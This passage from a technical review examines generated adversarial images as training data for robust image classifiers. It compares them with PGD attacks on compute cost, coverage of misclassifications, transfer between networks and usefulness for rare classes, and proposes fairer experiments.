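An ordinary training update takes about three units of computation. A defender with a stock of ready-made adversarial images could therefore make nine updates with the computation needed for one that perturbs images during training, not counting the computation used to generate the stock.

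The GPU time a PGD attack needs depends on the classifier. By Wang and colleagues' timings, the diffusion model EDM took about 0.03 GPU-seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training took about 0.017 GPU-seconds per image for the 28-layer network and 0.095 for the 70-layer one. If PGD accounts for 21/27 of this, attacking an image takes 0.013 GPU-seconds for the smaller network and 0.074 for the larger. For the smaller network, an attack takes less GPU time than generating a new image. For the larger one, generating an image takes less than half as much GPU time as an attack, so ready-made adversarial images could save computation even if the classifier trained on each only once. By these figures, generating all 50 million images in the largest run took about 440 GPU-hours, and the PGD attacks took about 2,100.

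The estimate assumes that generating an adversarial image takes no more computation than generating an ordinary one. This holds for a generator that has learned to fool the classifier, but not for guided sampling. The estimate also leaves out retraining the generator, which may take more computation than generating the images. The largest run updated the classifier about 98,000 times, and an image made to fool an early version may not fool a later one. Ordinary images don't go out of date in this way. After Dunn and colleagues' classifier had trained on stored adversarial images for 30 rounds, a newly retuned generator still fooled it.

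None of these studies compared ready-made adversarial images with fresh PGD at equal compute, and it isn't clear that anyone else has. Jiang and colleagues came closest. Their learned attackers halved training time and matched or beat PGD training, but they perturb each image anew at every update. A fair test would give both methods the same total compute, including that used to train and retrain the generator. It should also include PGD with fewer steps, a simpler way to save computation. A single step takes two forward passes instead of 20, though the one-step method that RobustBench lists reached only 43.21% on CIFAR-10, with a small network.

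## Which misclassifications generated examples cover

PGD can already generate a new attack on every training image, so generated adversarial images are most useful to a defender if they cause errors that PGD misses. Deceptive diffusion trains an ordinary diffusion model on adversarial images made by PGD. Beerens and colleagues say it can supply types of misclassification that are otherwise hard to find.

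A generator might make the classifier confuse pairs of classes that PGD rarely makes it confuse, or fool it with a different kind of change to the image. Its images might also fool many classifiers instead of one, or cover classes with few training images. An attack can do well in one of these ways and badly in another.

### Which class the classifier mistakes for which

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class, showing how often the classifier gives each possible answer. MNIST has ten classes, so the matrix has ten entries for correct answers, on the diagonal, and 90 for possible errors. Beerens and colleagues compared the matrices for their generated digits and for PGD's attacks, row by row. The correlations ranged from 0.79 for 3s to 0.98 for 5s, and six of the ten were at least 0.96. This suggests that the generative model reproduces PGD's confusions between pairs of classes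 more than it finds new ones.

A correlation over ten entries is a blunt measure, however. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of images that the classifier labels as $j$ in the two rows, each row has a mean of 0.1 and the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (p_j-0.1)(q_j-0.1)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j-0.1)^2\ \sum_j (q_j-0.1)^2}}$$

One large entry can dominate these sums. Take two invented rows for the digit 4:

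| Classifier's answer | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 | other digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generator | 80% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The two attacks have no errors in common apart from the 9s, yet their correlation is 0.96 because the 9s contribute 0.49 of the 0.54 in the numerator. A generator could therefore produce several new confusions and still have a correlation as high as those in most of the rows.

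A low correlation can also be misleading, because the rows include PGD's failures. If PGD fails on 40% of the 3s and turns the other 60% into 8s, while the classifier calls all the generated 3s 8s, the errors are of the same type but the correlation is only 0.81. Beerens and colleagues left PGD's failures out of the diffusion model's training data, so some of the lower correlations may reflect the missing failures rather than new errors.

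A better comparison would drop the diagonal, rescale each row to sum to 1 and take half the sum of the absolute differences. This gives the share of errors that would have to move to another class to make the rows match, which is 20% in the example of the 4s and zero in the example of the 3s. It would also need more than the 100 images per digit that Beerens and colleagues generated. If the classifier made a particular error on 1% of the generated images, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of missing it.

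A rare confusion may still be easy to produce with PGD. The attack on MNIST counted any wrong class as a success, so it mostly found the classes that were easiest to reach. A defender who wants 4s that are misclassified as 2s can run PGD with 2 as the target. Deceptive diffusion can generate more images of a rare confusion, but if it imitates its training data well, that confusion will be as rare in its output as in the training data.

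### Missing pairs and mode collapse

Adversarial generators can also miss some pairs of true and predicted classes entirely. When Dunn and colleagues tuned a GAN towards the answer "1", it produced no 0s that the classifier misclassified as 1s. There may be very few zeros that a decent classifier would label as ones, because a zero is a ring and a one is a stroke.

Before fine-tuning, the GAN produced images with intended label 0 that the classifier classified as 1, but none with intended label 1 that it classified as 0. Some of the images with intended label 0 may not have shown a zero, so they don't prove that adversarial zeros of this kind exist. They do suggest that the lack of such images after fine-tuning was partly due to the generator and not only to the classifier. In their attack on a different classifier, Song and colleagues produced 100 candidates for every pair of digits, because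 their latent search targets one chosen pair at a time.

A generator shared between pairs can fail on the difficult ones. Dunn and colleagues' loss averages over the images in a batch, so a generator that fools the classifier with nine digits can reach a low loss while failing on the tenth. An untargeted loss constrains the generator even less, because the generator can make the classifier label every 4 as a 9 and never produce any other misclassification of a 4.

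In the extreme case, the generator undergoes mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image whatever latent vector it receives. GANs are prone to this because the discriminator assesses whether images look real and may not penalise a lack of variety. Fine-tuning is another cause because the attack loss favours whichever images fool the classifier most easily. During training, a GAN can also move from one narrow set of images to another as the discriminator learns to recognise each, so its output may lack variety at any moment even though it keeps changing.

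A diffusion model trained only on denoising is less prone to mode collapse, because every training image contributes to its loss. The high correlations for deceptive diffusion are consistent with this, though a diffusion model fine-tuned to fool a classifier could still collapse.

A confusion matrix shows whether generated examples cover only a few pairs of true and predicted classes, but not how varied the examples within each pair are. If a generator draws the same slanted 7 a thousand times and the classifier labels each one a 1, the matrix is the same as for a thousand different 7s labeled as 1s. Measuring the distances between generated images would reveal the repetition.

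### Which changes to the picture cause the error

Deceptive diffusion probably causes most of its misclassifications through faint pixel perturbations, as PGD does. The digits it generates are new, but it was trained on images that differ from ordinary digits only by such perturbations. A generated image can therefore be far from every training image and still be misclassified because of pixel noise.

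Other generators change what the picture shows. Both the latent search and the GAN from Dunn and colleagues can alter a digit's shape. Generative Adversarial Training (GAT) can change colour, texture and composition. It also comes closest to controlling pose, because it can shift the viewpoint. AdvDiffuser's masked edits mainly alter an object's surroundings.

A recent attack searches for such changes in words. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use a language model that can also read images, together with a text-guided image editor. The attack needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients:

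1. The language model looks at a photograph and proposes three edits: a new background, different weather or light, and a different material or colour for the object.
2. The editor carries out each one, and the classifier scores the results.
3. The attack tries combinations of the edits and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.
4. The language model proposes new edits based on what worked, until the attack succeeds or has used 100 queries.

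An image counts as a success only if the language model also judges that the main object has stayed the same. The attack succeeded more often than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight ImageNet classifiers tested. An instruction found using one photograph often worked on others of the same class, so it can describe a general weakness in words that a defender can read and act on.

Edits to the background can add a second object, so the classifier's new answer may be right. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions mentioned another ImageNet class, and Song, Go and Jung counted it as a failure when the classifier answered with that class.

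*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) imitates the errors that classifiers make on real photographs. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean may misclassify a shark lying on sand, and ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. To create similar errors, NatADiff steers a diffusion model partly with a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so the picture picks up features of the wrong class. It keeps the weight of this prompt low because higher weights sometimes put an object of the wrong class into the picture.

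The researchers compare the generated images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Against ResNet-50, images with a randomly chosen wrong class had an FID of 77.3 from that collection, compared with 92.4 for ordinary classifier guidance (a lower FID means greater similarity). Choosing the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one gave an FID of 95.9, about the same as the 94.7 for ordinary photographs. By this measure, only the images with random wrong classes resemble natural errors, and their quality was lower.

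### Robustness to unseen kinds of attack

A classifier trained to resist one kind of change may still fail on another. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for this problem. It uses six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on: an $\ell_1$ perturbation, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The fog and snow are optimised to fool the classifier, and light optimised snow reduces accuracy more than heavy random snow.

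Raw accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, because some attacks are stronger than others. For each attack $A$, the benchmark therefore adds up a classifier's accuracy at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$ and divides by the best accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack achieved:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best trained accuracy}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

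A score of 50 means that the classifier is half as accurate as one prepared for the attack. Testing at several attack strengths also matters, because one classifier trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations looked robust to weak warping but failed under stronger warping.

The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column is the average score over the six unseen attacks, and the bounds use the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

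| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, bound 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, bound 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, bound 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, bound 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, bound 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, bound 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

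Some robustness carries over, since training with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4 tripled the score on unseen attacks. But raising the bound to 32 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score by 16 points and lowered the unseen score by more than ten. Part of this loss reflects the fall in clean accuracy. The choice of training attack also matters, since an $\ell_2$ bound of 1,200 gave almost the same $\ell_\infty$ score as an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4, and a better score on unseen attacks.

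These results are from 2019, and newer classifiers may do better. The results still show why a defender can't infer general robustness from a high score under PGD. GAT's broad robustness to attacks outside its training data suggests that varied training images may help. However, every attack in ImageNet-UA alters an existing photograph, so it doesn't test robustness to images generated from scratch.

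### Which classifiers the images fool

An adversarial image that fools only one network may reveal a quirk of that network's weights, while one that fools many is more likely to show a weakness in how classifiers learn the task. Song and colleagues tested this with images generated to fool an adversarially trained network. People had confirmed the class of every image, so none of the errors below come from the generator drawing the wrong digit.

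| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on latent-search images | Accuracy with added pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Same design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
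| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without pixel noise, the other networks classified most of the images correctly, although the original target had misclassified all of them. The digits were still harder than usual. A network of the same design with ordinary training misclassified 4.9% of them, about ten times its normal error rate.

Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered accuracy for four of the five other classifiers. This limit is three times the one covered by the two certified classifiers' guarantees, so some of the errors could come from the amount of noise alone. Testing with random noise of the same size would separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the pattern.

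Transfer is harder to measure without human labels. People disagreed with the intended label of 20% of the images that Dunn and colleagues made to fool Wong and Kolter's classifier. Other classifiers mislabelled between 9.0% and 20.2% of such images, excluding one that misread about half or more of every set. Badly drawn digits probably don't account for all of that transfer, although in principle they could. People also disagreed with the intended label of 10% of the images made to fool an undefended network, but the other classifiers, with the same exclusion, mislabelled only 1.3% to 2.7% of those.

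Recent attacks on ImageNet transfer much better. Collins and colleagues made images to fool ResNet-50 and tested them on eight other networks, including two adversarially trained ones.

| Images | Range of error rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 2.9–10.9% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 4.4–11.8% | 7.3% |
| Classifier guidance, random wrong class | 25.8–35.0% | 31.4% |
| Classifier guidance, similar wrong class | 29.7–44.3% | 38.9% |
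| NatADiff, random wrong class | 36.8–60.1% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 45.3–72.1% | 64.3% |

PGD's images hardly transferred to other networks. But PGD alters ordinary photographs, which are a poor baseline for generated pictures because Stable Diffusion may draw some classes badly even without an attack. When classifier guidance targeted random wrong classes, the average error rate on other networks was 31.4%, 34.5% or 34.2%, depending on which of three very different networks supplied the gradients. The similarity of these rates suggests that many of the errors would occur without any attack. NatADiff's lead over guidance is more convincing than its lead over PGD because NatADiff and guidance use the same generator, though NatADiff's prompt names two classes, which may also make its pictures more ambiguous.

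The version of NatADiff whose images transfer best from ResNet-50 to other networks also covers very few pairs of classes, because it targets only the wrong class most similar to each true class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it can cover only 1,000 of the 999,000 possible confusions, or about 0.1%. Collins and colleagues note that some of the resulting errors are subtle, such as mistaking one dog breed for a similar one.

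PGD is also a weak baseline, because other pixel attacks are designed to transfer between networks. Pan and colleagues tested one of these, DI-FGSM, using gradients from ResNet-50. It fooled three older convolutional networks 65.5% to 75.8% of the time, but four transformers only 17.7% to 24.0% of the time. Their diffusion-based edits reached 71.3% to 80.6% on the same convolutional networks and 50.9% to 59.3% on the transformers. The diffusion model's advantage was therefore larger on the transformers, which differ more from ResNet-50.

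The source network also matters a lot. Average success on the other networks was 65.0% with gradients from Swin-B, a transformer, but only 37.6% with gradients from Inception-v3. (The 43.0% average that Pan and colleagues give for Inception-v3 includes Inception-v3 itself.) Edits made with a third source network, Mixer-B, fooled four adversarially trained classifiers 62.8% of the time on average.

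Perturbations to existing images can also transfer well. In *NAT* (2025), generators trained to produce perturbations fooled 16 architectures 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 59.2% to 71.5% for four earlier generators of this type. NatADiff was tested differently, so these rates don't show which of the two methods transfers better.

### Rare classes

Beerens and colleagues also suggest that when some classes have few images, for example in healthcare, deceptive diffusion could produce errors that are hard to obtain with a traditional attack. They cite *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, in which Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained medical classifiers with extra synthetic images. The study supports using generators to supplement scarce medical data, but its images were not adversarial, so it is not evidence that making them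 adversarial adds any benefit.

Deceptive diffusion also needs examples of the rare class. If a class has 50 images and PGD succeeds on 86.5% of them, its success rate on MNIST, the diffusion model has only 43 attacked images to learn both the class and the attack from. It can generate any number of new images, but they may mostly repeat those 43. The MNIST experiment had about 5,000 attacked images per digit, so it did not test this case.

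A generator also trained on other images, such as unlabelled scans from several hospitals, could add variety. A defender could then perturb the generator's ordinary images with PGD while training the classifier, without an adversarial generator.

Wrong labels would do more harm in a rare class. Suppose a defender adds 950 generated images to a disease class with 50 real ones, and a fifth of the new images don't show the intended disease. The class would then contain 190 wrongly labelled images, nearly four times the number of real ones. Crowd workers can check digits, but specialists would have to check these labels.

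An attack on images of a rare disease produces missed diagnoses, while false alarms require images of healthy patients or common diseases that the classifier labels as the rare one. A classifier that seldom predicts a rare class may seldom do so under an untargeted attack either, so a defender who wants examples of false alarms would probably need to target that class explicitly.

### Measuring new coverage

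Leaving one type of misclassification out of the training data would test whether a generator can produce it anyway. A researcher could remove every 4 that PGD had turned into a 9, train deceptive diffusion on the rest, and count how many of its new 4s the classifier labels as 9s. People would have to confirm that the images show a 4. The researcher would also need to compare the count with that of a clean generator, which produces some misclassified images by accident. In Beerens and colleagues' test of a clean diffusion model, the classifier labeled two of 100 generated 7s as 3s. If a confusion occurs in 1% of images, the researcher would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

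The same approach works for kinds of change. A defender could train on altered shapes and colours, then test with new backgrounds and poses at several strengths. At least one test attack should use a different generator, because the classifier might learn to recognise quirks in the training generator's images. To find out whether the errors caused by deceptive diffusion's digits depend on faint noise, a researcher could blur the digits slightly and classify them again, with blurred ordinary digits as a control. If most of the errors disappeared, the new images would add little to the kinds of change that PGD already covers.

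MNIST would be enough for a first experiment on rare classes. A researcher could keep all of the test 7s but only 50 of the training 7s, then train three classifiers with PGD: one on the reduced dataset, one on that dataset plus ordinary generated 7s, and one on that dataset plus the same number of generated adversarial 7s. Both generators should learn only from the reduced dataset, since a generator that had seen the missing 7s would give its classifier an unfair advantage.
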